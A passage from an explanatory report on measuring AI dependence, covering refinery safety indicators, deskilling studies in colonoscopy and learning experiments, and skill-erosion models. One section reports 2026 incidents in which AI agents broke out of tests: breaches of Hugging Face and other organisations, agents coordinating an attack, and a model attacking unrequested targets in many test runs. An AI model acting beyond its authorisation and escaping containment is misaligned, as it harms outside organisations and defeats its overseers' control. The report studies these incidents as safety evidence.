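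Consultants who surveyed 1,080 employees at the refinery in late 2004 reported "an exceptional degree of fear of catastrophic incidents". The refinery's own safety plan of 15 March 2005 included a warning that someone would probably be killed at the site within 12 to 18 months. On 17 March, six days before the explosion, the refinery's head told supervisors that the year's safety performance so far "may be the best ever".

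At the Board's urging, BP set up the BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007), usually called the Baker panel after its chairman, James Baker. It examined BP's five American refineries and found that the company had mistaken improving injury rates for evidence of acceptable process safety. The panel also warned that time without a major accident doesn't necessarily mean that all is well and can make people complacent.

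The federal workplace safety agency had also relied on injury rates. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board found that the agency focused its inspections on sites with high rates and so paid less attention to rare catastrophes. If Estmark's inspectors visited only the hospitals with the highest death rates, they would skip those where the steward performed best, although the staff there might have the least practice working without it.

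Texas City is strong evidence that a low injury rate can coexist with a high risk of explosion. It is weaker evidence that the precursors predicted this explosion, because investigators who look back from a disaster nearly always find near misses. To know whether eight releases in one unit were an unusual warning, one would have to count releases at similar units that never exploded. The rise from 399 to 607 is more convincing because BP recorded it before the explosion, although a fuller comparison would need figures from other refineries.

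### The indicators refineries adopted afterwards

The Board asked the American Petroleum Institute (API), the oil industry's trade association, and the main refinery workers' union to develop common measures of process safety. An industry group had already started work on such measures in 2006. CCPS's *Process Safety Metrics* describes how the group's 2007 definitions became the basis of an API standard released in 2010. The current edition of that standard, *Recommended Practice 754* (2021), sorts indicators into four tiers.

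The contents list of the previous edition (API, 2016) shows what each tier covers. Tiers 1 and 2 count past process safety events. Tier 3 counts challenges to safety systems, meaning occasions when a protective system had to work. Tier 4 measures how well people follow procedures and manage safety. For example, an overdue equipment inspection can show a weakness before anything has leaked.

Refineries can learn something from a year without an explosion because the lower tiers still produce data. But API considers only Tiers 1 and 2 suitable for nationwide public reporting and intends the other two for use inside each plant, so outsiders see mainly the measures that change last. If Estmark's steward followed the same practice, parliament would hear about grid failures but never about the times the last safeguard prevented one.

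The U.S. Chemical Safety Board accepted the standard as an adequate response in its *Recommendation Status Change Summary* (2022), 15 years after the recommendation. It noted that no regulators, environmental groups or community leaders had served on the drafting committee. The Board checked whether the standard contained the right kinds of indicator, so its acceptance does not show how well the lower tiers predict explosions.

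### AI agents that reached outside systems in 2026

In 2026 AI companies reported several incidents that could serve as precursor data for an AI steward. They involved agents, which are AI systems that use software tools to carry out tasks. In July, agents built by OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking ability. At the end of the month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three outside organisations during wrongly configured tests, and in September it disclosed a fourth incident. That month OpenAI also reported that its agents had probed US government websites.

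These incidents share at least two possible causes with a serious failure of a steward. The agents acted beyond what people had authorised, and the barriers meant to contain them failed. The incidents also weaken the argument from good conduct under supervision, since the July attack and Anthropic's breaches happened during tests of the systems.

The number of incidents depends on what counts as one. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated the July attack and reported that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. An assessor could count this as one incident or as 700, and a trend would be meaningless if companies counted differently.

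The reports also came late. The attack on Hugging Face lasted from 11 to 13 July, and the company made it public on 16 July. OpenAI did not conclude until 20 July that its own agents were the likely attackers, and the detailed reports followed on 26 August. Anthropic's disclosure on 30 July covered tests that went back to April, so a graph of publicly known incidents drawn in mid-July would have included none of Anthropic's. With delays of up to four months, the most recent part of such a graph will usually show too few incidents, and a real increase can look like a decline.

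A rate also needs a denominator, such as the number of test runs or the hours agents worked with access to outside systems. Without one, nobody can tell whether more incidents mean agents have become more dangerous or companies are running more of them. More disclosures could also mean companies have started to look harder for incidents, much as better registration may have raised the Soviet infant mortality figures.

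Controlled tests avoid the problem because the testers count every run, including those where nothing went wrong. The Next Web reported in September 2026 on simulated tests by the UK government's AI Security Institute. An early version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out an attack that nobody had asked for, on targets outside its task, in 29.2 percent of runs. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so in 6.3 percent. The testers had switched off OpenAI's protective filters for Astra, so we cannot assume it would attack at the same rate in ordinary use.

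AI agents could pass every test run and still cause many incidents in use. By the rule of three, 3,000 test runs without an unauthorised intrusion are compatible with a risk of 0.1 percent per run. If a company ran its agents a million times a year under the same conditions, the test result would be consistent with up to 1,000 intrusions a year.

The incidents were also far from catastrophic, and Sienicki and Sienicki's demand for separate evidence of each step applies here too. The July attack is evidence that a failure can start and that a barrier can fail, and the number of agents that joined in suggests how a failure might spread. But people could still intervene, and OpenAI later paused some of its training. How often such an intrusion would lead to irreversible harm is as unknown as the one in 2,000 for Estmark's grid.

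Estmark could still collect better data than anyone had in 2026. Its parliament could set a fixed definition of an unauthorised action and require the steward's operators to report each one within days, along with the number of tasks the steward carried out. It would also need someone independent of the operators to look for incidents, because in July the victim announced the attack before the company running the agents had traced it to them.

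## Testing whether people can still do the work without AI

A log of near misses can help Estmark estimate how often its steward will fail. The number of people who would die in a failure depends on whether hospital staff can take over, which records from ordinary days can't show. To find out, the hospitals have to measure unaided performance, which is how well people do a task once they no longer have the AI.

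### Why results with AI hide the decline

Suppose that in the first years after the handover, Estmark's doctors still check every scan the steward reads. The steward misses 3 percent of tumours, and a doctor working alone misses 20 percent. If their mistakes are unrelated, both miss the same tumour 0.6 percent of the time (3 percent of 20 percent). The doctors then get out of practice, until a doctor working alone would miss 60 percent. Meanwhile, the steward improves and misses only 1 percent. Together they still miss 0.6 percent, so the hospital's results don't change. But if the steward broke down, the doctors would miss three times as many tumours as they would have missed alone at the start.

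A faint tumour is hard for both the doctor and the steward to see, so the doctor catches fewer of the steward's mistakes than this sum assumes. The doctor's skill then affects the joint result even less, and its loss is even harder to notice. Doctors in Estmark don't read scans today, so the hospitals' success rate measures only the steward's performance.

### Polish doctors on days without AI

The most discussed field evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor passes a camera through the bowel and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The usual measure of a doctor's skill is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma or cancer. A clinic can calculate this rate within months. A missed adenoma usually takes years to become cancer, and longer to kill the patient, so deaths would reveal a decline in skill far too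 late. According to *Human-machine collaboration in colorectal cancer screening*, researchers still lack the long-term studies that would show whether finding more small growths with AI reduces deaths.

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examined four Polish clinics that began using AI at the end of 2021. The AI marks suspicious spots on the doctor's screen. Because the clinics were taking part in a trial, the AI switched on automatically on some days and stayed off on others. The study compared examinations from the three months before the AI arrived with examinations on AI-free days in the three months afterwards. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Their detection rate without AI fell from 28.4 percent (226 of 795 examinations) to 22.4 percent (145 of 648).

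Medical papers often express such a change as an odds ratio, where 1 means no change. The odds here are the number of examinations that found something divided by the number that found nothing. They fell from 226/569 (0.40) to 145/503 (0.29), a ratio of 0.73. After adjusting for differences between patients and between doctors, Budzyń and colleagues estimated a ratio of 0.69, with a 95 percent confidence interval (roughly the range of values that fit the data) of 0.53 to 0.89.

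Before they ever used AI, the doctors found adenomas in 28.4 percent of examinations. In those later months, they found them in 25.3 percent of examinations on the days with AI. Anyone who looked only at the later months would credit the AI with a gain of about three percentage points and miss the decline from the earlier rate. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that many randomised trials overstate the benefit of AI in this way, because the doctors working without it may already have lost some of their skill. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, replies that one would have to check in each trial whether those doctors had used AI before.

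Fewer adenomas among the later patients could also explain the 25.3 percent, because the rate would then have dropped both with and without AI. Poland suspended its national bowel screening programme on 1 January 2022, in the middle of the study, and the clinics used the free capacity to take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. The later patients on AI-free days were slightly younger and more often male. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age and sex but couldn't adjust for unrecorded differences.

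Zhou adds that the paper leaves unclear whether the trial had randomly assigned all the later patients. The paper also does not report how long the doctors spent looking for growths as they withdrew the camera. Hurrying more in the later months could alone have lowered the detection rate. The two clinics with the highest rates at the start also had the largest falls, which can happen when a high first measurement is partly luck.

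Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026), in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, find it hard to reconcile a real loss of skill with two other results, neither of which showed a statistically significant fall. The first is a weak objection, because the average number of adenomas per examination fell from 0.54 to 0.43, about a fifth, and the detection rate fell by about the same proportion. The second is a stronger objection, because it concerns advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, which stayed at about 0.06 per examination. But advanced adenomas are so rare that the data would also fit a rise or fall of about half.

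Budzyń, Romańczyk and their colleague Yuichi Mori described the study as hypothesis-generating in a reply to published letters about it. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in medical diagnosis, also treats the study as an early signal because it rests on a single before-and-after comparison.

### Norwegian doctors after the AI had gone

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) found no significant loss in a larger study, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*. They followed 13 doctors at three Norwegian clinics through 5,013 examinations. Each doctor worked first without AI, then with it, and then without it again.

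| | Polish study | Norwegian study |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 19, all experienced | 6 experienced, 7 less experienced |
| Examinations without AI | 795 before, 648 after | 1,753 before, 1,521 after |
| Timing of the second unaided test | While the doctors used AI on other days | After the clinics had withdrawn the AI |
| What counted as a find | An adenoma or cancer | A growth of 5 mm or more, by the doctor's estimate |
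| Period | Six months | November 2021 to June 2025 |
| Odds ratio, after compared with before | 0.69 (0.53–0.89) | Experienced: 0.93 (0.76–1.12); less experienced: 1.03 (0.79–1.34) |

The experienced Norwegian doctors found a growth in 28.3 percent of examinations before using AI and 27.2 percent afterwards. The lower end of the study's interval, a ratio of 0.76, would mean a fall to about 23 percent, so the interval excludes a fall as large as the Polish estimate, to about 21 percent. But ratios between 0.76 and 0.89 fit both studies, so both are compatible with a moderate fall, to between 23 and 26 percent. The Norwegian ratio for experienced doctors is also not adjusted for changes in their patients. Fewer of the later patients had come for check-ups after earlier growths, and such patients have more growths to find, so even the small fall may have nothing to do with AI.

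The study can't rule out that doctors lost skill while they were using AI, because they used it in every examination during that phase. The experienced doctors' final phase came about four months after the middle one, on average. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that a loss like the Polish one may be temporary and fade once doctors stop using AI. Their measure would also miss a decline in detection limited to growths under 5 mm, though these are the least likely to become dangerous.

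The experienced doctors may not have relied on the AI much, since they found no more growths with it (26.7 percent) than without it. The less experienced doctors found more with it. Their detection rate rose from 31.9 to 39.5 percent, then fell to 36.3 percent after the AI was removed. That final rate may be higher than the first because of who did the examinations, since the three of the seven doctors who had started with the lowest rates each did 25 or fewer in the last phase. Comparing each doctor with his or her own earlier record gives the ratio of 1.03, which is practically no change. These doctors had also gained about 17 more months of experience by then. Without a similar group that never used AI, nobody can tell whether they would have improved if they had never used it.

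In both studies, the doctors still carried out every examination themselves, with the AI assisting. Estmark's doctors handed over the whole task ten years ago, so neither study can show how much skill they have lost. Models that extrapolate from such studies to decades of use start from an effect of uncertain size.

### Experiments on learning and reasoning

Outside hospitals, researchers can randomly assign who gets AI, which removes the problem of changing patients. But their experiments are usually short and mostly show whether people learn something new, not whether experts forget what they know.

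In an early test of this kind, Bastani and colleagues let high-school students practise mathematics with a chatbot built on GPT-4, a model from 2023. *Designing Against Deskilling* (Maier, Schwabe and colleagues, 2026) reports that students with unrestricted access did better than other students during practice but worse in a later exam without AI, and didn't notice that they were doing worse. Asking Estmark's doctors whether they still feel competent would therefore be a poor substitute for testing them. A restricted version of the chatbot, which gave hints instead of full answers, prevented the loss. However, such restrictions can discourage weaker students, and some people find ways around them.

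*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu et al., 2026) found a similar pattern with a newer model. In its reading experiment, one group solved five problems with GPT-5 in a sidebar and then three more without it, while a control group solved all eight without AI. In both reading and fraction arithmetic, AI improved people's results at first, but once it was removed they did worse than the control group and gave up more easily. A low score without AI can therefore mean that people have lost the skill or that they are not trying as hard.

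*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (Wu, Belem and colleagues, 2026) mentions similar findings from programming. Shen and Tamkin (2026) found that AI help could weaken people's understanding of code and their ability to read and debug it, though some ways of using AI preserved learning.

In an experiment by Wu and colleagues, 124 people solved puzzles in which they used five clues to put six objects in order. Everyone first worked alone. For the next 20 minutes, two of the three groups could ask a simulated AI for help. Each request revealed the right place for one object and deducted a small number of points, with a larger deduction for one group than the other. Everyone then worked alone again. Between the first and last parts, the group without AI sped up by 1.95 correctly placed objects per minute, the group with the larger deduction by 1.66, and the group with the smaller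 deduction by 1.32. This is only weak evidence that help with a smaller deduction slowed learning, because the difference passed only a lenient statistical test and all three groups were equally accurate by the end.

The same experiment shows how aided results mislead. Wu and colleagues used each person's speed in the middle part to predict their speed in the last part. On average, the predictions were too high by 0.22 objects per minute for people who had asked for AI help and too low by 0.15 for people who had not.

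Maier and colleagues had 704 people practise fractions and then answer six questions without AI. During practice, people with an ordinary AI assistant got 77 percent right, compared with 68 percent in the group without one. In the test, they got 62 percent right, compared with 65 percent in the group that had practised without the assistant. An assessor who saw only the practice scores would have put the AI group ahead. The small difference in the test could easily be chance, since the odds ratio was 0.80 with an interval from 0.42 to 1.51, which is compatible with either a serious loss or a sizeable gain.

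Some participants also got feedback after each exercise on how much of the work they had handed to the AI. They asked for complete answers less often and did better in the test than participants who used AI without feedback (odds ratio 1.51, 0.98 to 2.33). The interval just includes no effect, although the result passed the researchers' planned one-sided test. Participants who got feedback still did only about as well as those who had practised without AI. Giving more points to people who asked for less help did not improve test scores.

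The results may differ because people used the AI differently. Maier and colleagues' assistant gave a complete answer only on request, and fewer than 40 percent of people ever requested one when they had no feedback or extra points. In Liu and colleagues' study, 61 percent reported using the AI mainly to get answers. The loss seems to depend on whether the AI replaces people's own thinking, and Estmark's steward replaces nearly all of it.

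Using a tool does not always weaken a person's own skill. Margondai and colleagues cite two reviews, of 79 and 54 classroom studies, in which students who used calculators got better at mathematics. They hypothesize that AI could be different because it takes over the reasoning as well as the arithmetic.

### What pilots keep and what they lose

Airline pilots have worked with automation for much longer than doctors. Margondai and colleagues summarise a 2014 study by Casner and colleagues, in which pilots largely kept their manual flying skills but became worse at the cognitive tasks of keeping track of the situation, working out what had failed and deciding what to do next. Automation also let their minds wander.

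The evidence on manual skills is mixed. In their reply about the Polish study, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori cite a 2016 study as evidence that too much automation had weakened pilots' manual flying. A test in Estmark should therefore cover both manual skills and reasoning. A doctor might still be able to insert a breathing tube but not work out why the patient had stopped breathing.

### Designing an unaided test

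Hospitals don't need to preserve every skill. In a letter with the same title as the Polish study, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) point out that doctors who hand over one task may use the time well elsewhere. They consider this unsafe only if a hospital fails to preserve the skills people need when the AI is missing or wrong. For each task, Estmark could ask whether patients would be seriously harmed before the steward was running again. By that test, hospitals would need to preserve the skills for reading emergency scans, calculating doses and deciding whom to treat first, but not for writing routine letters.

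Van de Sande and colleagues recommend auditing work with and without AI as separate indicators, and Sánchez also concludes that hospitals should measure both. Estmark also needs a third test condition, in which the steward is running but gives a wrong answer. In studies that Sánchez reviewed, doctors' accuracy fell sharply when the AI made a mistake, and even doctors trained to use AI followed bad advice. Testers could plant errors in simulated cases and record how many the staff catch.

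For the unaided part of the test, the testers have to remove everything the steward contributes. If the steward normally lists the most urgent scans first, a doctor who gets the list in that order is still receiving help.

Old scans make good test material, because later treatment has shown which patients had tumours, and testing doctors on them puts nobody at risk. Every doctor can read an equally difficult set, so changes in the patients can't distort the result, as they may have in Poland. But scans don't test how staff diagnose failures or set priorities. For that, hospitals need drills in which the steward stops in the middle of a simulated shift and a whole ward has to carry on without it.

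People may also try harder in an exam than in their ordinary work. To check for this, hospitals could ask doctors to record their own reading of some current scans before they see the steward's. Patients would lose nothing. Expecting the steward's help might make these scores too low, though. Budzyń and colleagues cite an experiment in which doctors found fewer breast cancers when they expected help from AI. The exam would then give an upper estimate of what doctors can do, and the readings of current scans a lower one.

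The testers should choose doctors at random from all hospitals and age groups, since confident doctors are more likely to volunteer. The steward should not choose the doctors or mark their answers. Testing the same people every year shows how each one changes, but it also gives them practice that their colleagues don't get. Estmark could retest half of each year's group and replace the other half. If the retested doctors do better than those being tested for the first time, the tests are probably helping them keep up their skills.

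Pedersen and colleagues calculated that they needed 688 examinations in each phase for an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise from 30 to 35 percent. Estmark could collect 700 readings by giving 20 scans to each of 35 doctors, though it would need somewhat more readings because one doctor's answers tend to be similar. That would be enough to judge the workforce but not a single doctor, since someone who can find 80 percent of tumours might, by luck alone, find anywhere from 12 to 20 in a set of 20.

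How often Estmark needs to test depends on how long it takes to recognise a decline. If it acts only after two low rounds in a row, a decline that starts just after one round takes two full intervals to recognise. That is two years with yearly tests, as in the earlier calculation. With tests every three years it is six, which would delay the response from year 8 to year 12, when the correction window closes. Tests need to be more frequent in the first year because, if the Polish result is right, doctors' attention can slip within three months.

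The best baseline comes from testing doctors before the handover. Comparing doctors with and without the steward afterwards can't replace those tests, because part of the steward's apparent advantage may be the doctors' decline, as the Polish figures show. Estmark held no such tests, but its hospitals still have doctors' scan reports from before the handover. Checking those reports against the patients' eventual diagnoses would show how many tumours doctors used to miss. Today's doctors should read the same scans, with the same patient notes and as much time.

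A fall from the baseline doesn't prove that the steward caused it, because doctors also age and medical schools change. Estmark could randomly choose some departments to work one day a week without the steward, then compare their scores with the other departments' a year later. If the departments that practiced do better, lack of practice is at least part of the cause. Van de Sande and colleagues recommend such practice anyway, as a safeguard.

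### Lost skills and skills never learned

Doctors' average score on a test without AI can fall even if no doctor forgets anything, because doctors who never learned the skill replace those who did. Ordinary data on AI use would not reveal this. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes a "stock–formation gap" in such data, which mostly show how people use the skills they already have and hardly show whether the next generation is acquiring them. Controlled studies can measure whether people are acquiring skills, but not on the scale at which people now use AI.

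To tell the two apart, the testers have to compare doctors who trained before the handover with their own earlier results. Doctors who trained later have none, so the testers have to compare them with people who were at the same career stage before the handover. Suppose Estmark's first round of tests, combined with the old reports, gives these figures.

| Share of tumours found without the steward | Before the handover | Year 10 |
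|---|---|---|
| Senior doctors who trained before the handover (same people) | 80% | 70% |
| Doctors in their fifth year of practice (different people) | 75% | 40% |

The senior doctors have lost 10 percentage points. The younger ones are 35 points behind their predecessors, and most of that gap is skill they never acquired. Suppose both groups already had these scores in year 6, when half of the doctors were senior. The average would then have been 55 percent. By year 10 only one doctor in ten is senior, so the average is 43 percent, although neither group has got worse. An assessor who saw only the averages might prescribe refresher courses for everyone, when nine doctors in ten need to learn the skill from the beginning.

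Estmark can get these figures from a single round of tests, without waiting two years for a trend. But a response to tests in year 10 would take effect only in year 13, a year after the last doctors who can teach the skill retire. Those doctors would have to start teaching before the investigation is finished.

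## Estimating whether lost skills would come back

Tests without the steward can show how much skill Estmark's doctors have lost, but not how long they would need to regain it. The correction window closes in year 12 only on the assumption that rebuilding the skill without experienced teachers would be very slow. Missing that date would be harmful but bearable if new doctors could learn to read scans from textbooks within two years, and disastrous if they needed thirteen.

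Nobody has observed a profession relearn a skill after leaving it to AI for a decade. Several research groups have built mathematical models of how skill and AI use affect each other, and in some of these a society permanently loses a skill. Jolakoski, Trajanov and colleagues (2026) built one such model in *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution*, but they call irreversible decline caused by AI a modelling hypothesis and an open empirical question. The models can show which measurements would help to answer that question.

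### How a society can get stuck

A system is bistable if it can settle in either of two stable states under the same conditions. For example, two hospitals could have the same steward. In one, the doctors still read scans themselves. They are good at it, so they have reason to continue, and younger colleagues learn from them. In the other, no doctor reads scans, and one who tried would do badly at first and soon go back to relying on the steward. Each hospital could stay as it is for years, even though the steward is equally good in both.

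A system with two stable states may not recover when the conditions that changed it return to normal, an effect known as hysteresis. Frigerio, Caruso and colleagues (2026) give a numerical example in *Modeling the Coevolution of Human Skills and AI Adoption*. People in their model choose between working alone and using AI, and fully skilled work without AI is worth 1. As the benefit of AI slowly rises, few people use it until the benefit reaches about 0.925, when most people switch to it. If the benefit then falls, they keep using AI until the benefit drops to about 0.325. Between those two values, the number of users depends on what happened earlier.

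Frigerio and colleagues' model also includes an effect that discourages AI use, because AI-assisted work becomes more alike, and so less valuable, as more people produce it. In the basic version of the model, a society has two stable states only if the loss of skill outweighs this effect. The effect might protect novelists, but it would hardly protect Estmark's doctors, since a correct diagnosis is just as valuable when every other hospital would make the same one.

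### The delegation model

Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, track people's skill, H, and the share of tasks they delegate to AI, D. Both run from 0 to 1. Skill changes at the speed

dH/dt = a(H + e)(1 − H)(1 − D) − bHD.

The part before the minus sign is learning, and a sets its pace. People learn only from tasks they still do themselves (1 − D). They learn faster the more they already know (H + e), but more slowly as they approach mastery (1 − H). The small number e, normally 0.01, lets people with no skill learn a little. The part after the minus sign is forgetting, and b sets its pace. People forget fastest when they have a lot of skill and delegate everything.

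A second equation describes delegation:

dD/dt = g(K − H)(1 − D)D + qD²(1 − D).

K is the AI's capability, measured on the same scale as human skill. People delegate more when the AI is better than they are and when others already delegate a lot. The numbers g and q set the strength of these two motives.

When K is below 1, the equations have two stable states. People either keep all their skill and delegate nothing, or lose all of it and delegate everything. Once K reaches 1, only full delegation is stable. Estmark's steward already reads scans better than the doctors did, so in this model the doctors would never go back to reading scans by choice while the steward was available.

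Park and colleagues also simulated 100 people over 200 steps, with some random variation and a 5 percent chance at each step that the AI would fail. Average skill stayed above 0.80 when AI capability was below 0.80. It ended at 0.59 when capability was 0.85, and at 0.16, almost three-quarters lower, when capability was 0.90. They estimated the critical threshold at about 0.85, and it stayed between about 0.82 and 0.92 when they varied their other assumptions.

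In the equations, the threshold is a capability of 1. Park and colleagues attribute the lower figure of 0.85 to random variation, which pushes some people into dependence early. Their simulated people also all started with about 80 percent of full skill and delegated about 10 percent of their tasks. The outcome of a bistable system can depend on where it starts, so the 0.85 figure does not depend on AI alone.

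In the same simulations, with AI capability at 0.90, making people work without AI one day in five raised average skill from 0.16 to 0.31. Park and colleagues correctly describe this as preserving 92 percent more skill, but people would still have less than a third of full skill. Two days in five raised the average to 0.53. If the model is right, one practice day a week in Estmark's hospitals would reduce the loss but not prevent it.

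### The imitation model

Lambiotte (2026), in *Skill erosion, individual memory and the reversibility of AI adoption*, starts from how people copy one another. Everyone works either alone or with AI. A person who works alone earns an amount equal to their skill, s, which runs from 0 to 1. In the simplest version, everyone who works with AI earns the same fixed benefit. Skill changes at these speeds:

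- working alone: ds/dt = λ(1 − s)
- working with AI: ds/dt = −λs

The rate λ sets how fast people both learn and forget. Unlike in the delegation model, complete beginners learn fastest, because they have the most left to learn.

Every so often, each person looks at a randomly chosen colleague. If the colleague works differently, the person copies them with a probability of 0.5 + 0.4 × (the colleague's earnings − the person's own). Someone who sees a colleague earning 0.5 more will therefore switch 70 percent of the time. People see what the colleague earns but don't know what they would earn after switching. An AI user who copies an expert starts working alone with whatever skill the user has left.

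In a society of experts, everyone earns 1, so AI spreads only if its benefit is above 1. Returning to unaided work is harder once everyone has used AI for so long that they have no skill left. A person who then stops using it earns almost nothing at first, improves with practice, and may go back to AI at any time. The society returns to unaided work only if each person who stops wins over more than one other person, on average, before going back. Lambiotte proves that this happens when their skill, averaged over the time they work without AI, is greater than the benefit of AI.

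In the main example, the relearning rate λ is a fifth of the rate at which people reconsider how they work, and the society returns to working without AI only if the benefit of using it falls below 0.32. If people relearn twice as fast, this threshold rises to 0.49. Lambiotte checked the 0.32 threshold by putting 20 holdouts among 10,000 simulated AI users. The holdouts could still start a return at a benefit of 0.30, but not at 0.34.

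The speed of forgetting does not affect this threshold, because the holdouts start with no skill however quickly they lost it. But it does affect how easily a society becomes dependent on AI. In another set of simulations, few people used AI when its benefit was 0.6. Lambiotte raised the benefit to 1.2 for a while, as a period of low prices might do, and then returned it to 0.6. People always went back to working alone after 15 units of time at the higher benefit, but always stayed with AI after 17. If people reconsidered their use of AI about once a week, 17 units would be about four months. When people forgot faster, a shorter period at the higher benefit was enough to make them stay with AI.

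The model suits programmers or writers, who can choose their own tools, better than it suits Estmark's hospitals, where a ministry decides. Lambiotte found that two stable states also appear under other rules for copying, but at different thresholds. If AI is more useful to skilled people, the range of benefits that produces two stable states narrows, from a width of 0.24 to 0.05 in one test. The figure of 0.32 is therefore only an illustration, and the more general result is that reversing the dependence can require a much larger change than the one that started it.

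### Equal averages with opposite outcomes

In an example with 100 people in the imitation model, at a benefit of 0.6, 70 use AI and 30 work alone. Sixty of the 100 are fully skilled, and the other 40 have no skill. The outcome depends on which people are skilled.

In a group of 100 people where 70 use AI and 60 are skilled, the outcome depends on which people are skilled. If all 30 who work alone are skilled, along with 30 of the AI users, everyone eventually returns to working alone. If only 10 of those who work alone are skilled, along with 50 of the AI users, everyone ends up using AI. These examples follow from a boundary that Lambiotte fitted to simulations of 5,000 people.

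People give up AI when they see others doing well without it. Skilled AI users also help lost skills come back, because they bring some skill with them if they switch, but that skill fades the longer they put off switching. In this setting, a given amount of skill contributes about three times as much to recovery in someone who works without AI as in an AI user.

Average skill alone still correctly predicted the outcome of about 86 percent of the simulations in this setting. Lambiotte raised this to about 97 percent by using each group's average skill and the spread of skill among those who worked by themselves.

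### How long relearning takes in each model

Suppose the AI disappears and people with no skill have to do all the work themselves. In the delegation model, D is then 0, and skill grows at the speed a(H + e)(1 − H). Solving this equation gives the time it takes to reach a skill of H:

t = ln[(H + e) / (e(1 − H))] / (a(1 + e)).

When e is 0.01, people reach half of full skill after ln(102)/(1.01a), or about 4.6/a. In the imitation model, skill after time t is 1 − exp(−λt), so people reach half after ln(2)/λ, or about 0.69/λ.

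When people are close to mastery, H + e is close to 1, so the rates a and λ mean almost the same thing. If Estmark finds that doctors who are almost fully skilled need two years of practice to close half of their remaining gap to full skill, both rates are about 0.35 a year. The table shows how long people with no skill would need to reach half of full skill.

| Assumption | Formula | Estmark |
|---|---|---|
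| Imitation model | 0.69/λ | 2 years |
| Delegation model, e = 0.25 | 1.4/a | 4 years |
| Delegation model, e = 0.10 | 2.3/a | 6.5 years |
| Delegation model, e = 0.01 | 4.6/a | 13 years |
| Published estimate of 1/(ae), e = 0.01 | 100/a | About 290 years |

The last row is a mistake. Park and colleagues put the recovery time at about 1/(ae), which is 2,000 units in their simulations, where a is 0.05, but their own equation gives 92. The estimate of 2,000 assumes people keep learning as slowly as they do at zero skill, but at half of full skill they learn about 25 times as fast. Even at the starting speed, reaching half of full skill would take only 1,000 units.

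Elsewhere in the paper, Park and colleagues report a recovery time of 77.8 units, which fits the equation if people start with 1 percent of full skill instead of none. Yet they also write that a society that delegates for a decade would need centuries to recover, and that relearning is orders of magnitude slower than the original loss. At the rates used in their simulations, people who delegate everything take about 130 units to fall from half of full skill to 1 percent, but would take only about 78 to regain it without AI.

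People in the delegation model are trapped because they keep delegating while a better AI is available. The equations don't support the stronger claim that they couldn't recover if the AI were removed. That would be true only if e were exactly zero and people had lost all their skill. If the steward failed, Estmark would still be in trouble because patients can't wait 13 years, but the loss would not be permanent.

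The two models make similar predictions for people who have lost only a little skill. A doctor whose skill has fallen to 0.7 would regain half of the loss in 0.69/λ in the imitation model and 0.88/a in the delegation model. It would therefore be hard to distinguish the models by studying slightly rusty experts, although their predictions differ more than sixfold for people who start with no skill.

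People relearning a skill they once had probably don't start from nothing. *AI as Teammate* (2026), on medical training, describes deskilled learners as losing fluency but keeping some knowledge of the task. In principle, the remedy is to bring back the practice that AI displaced. That is encouraging for Estmark's senior doctors, but not for the younger ones, who never had the skill.

### The evidence behind the models

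Park and colleagues estimated the forgetting rate b from four cases of people using AI or other automation. They divided the share of skill lost by the length of exposure, and adjusted for the fact that people with less skill have less to lose. For pilots, they used a study in which 38 percent failed basic tests of awareness, and treated this as a 38 percent loss of average skill. But if the pilots who failed had each lost a tenth of their skill and the others none, the average loss would be under 4 percent, and the forgetting rate would be about a twelfth of their estimate.

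Frigerio and colleagues based their estimate for doctors on the Polish colonoscopy study, whose result may partly reflect changes in the patients. They also assumed constant exposure to AI, although those doctors worked without it on some days. The resulting rate implies that doctors who delegated everything to AI would lose half their skill in about 35 weeks. The rate for pilots implies that the same loss would take 29 years. The researchers cite earlier work that puts the time to lose half of a cognitive skill at weeks to months.

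None of the four cases provides a learning rate, *a*. Park and colleagues set *a* to 1 when they estimated forgetting, and their formula leaves learning out. They estimated *a* by fitting the skill equation to mathematics scores from PISA, an international test of 15-year-olds, in 15 countries between 2003 and 2022, with internet access as the measure of delegation. This gave a learning rate of 0.013, with an interval from 0.008 to 0.038.

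People with internet access don't necessarily let a computer do their mathematics, and scores may have fallen for other reasons, including changes in teaching and the pandemic. Park and colleagues accept that they can't tell from the data what caused the decline. They stress that their model explains 95 percent of the variation with only three parameters. But a much cruder curve, with a separate level for each country and one shared rate of decline, explains 96 percent, so most of the variation comes from some countries scoring higher than others. That curve needs 16 parameters, and the model does better on the standard measure that penalises extra parameters. Still, internet access rose in these countries, so their scores can't show how skill recovers after people lose access to a technology.

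Whether lost skills would come back depends heavily on the learning rate, a. At 1 per week, people with no skill would regain half of full skill in under five weeks, but at 0.013 per year they would need about 350 years. The simulations use 0.05 per step, but a step has no set length, so that value can't show how long recovery would take.

AI capability is just as hard to measure. Park and colleagues divided AI models' scores on four tests, such as medical and law exams, by those of human experts. GPT-4 averaged 0.86 in 2023 and GPT-4.1 reached 0.96 in 2025, so both would exceed the threshold of 0.85. But passing an exam is easier than doing a job, and they treat the figures as upper limits. They also call the threshold a hypothesis and say current evidence supports their forgetting rates but not the existence of two stable states.

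Lambiotte did not fit the imitation model to any data and says so. Its thresholds therefore can't be used to predict when a real society would get stuck. The model is mainly useful for identifying quantities that would matter if people do copy successful colleagues, and hospitals and companies could measure these.

### The nuclear material that had to be made again

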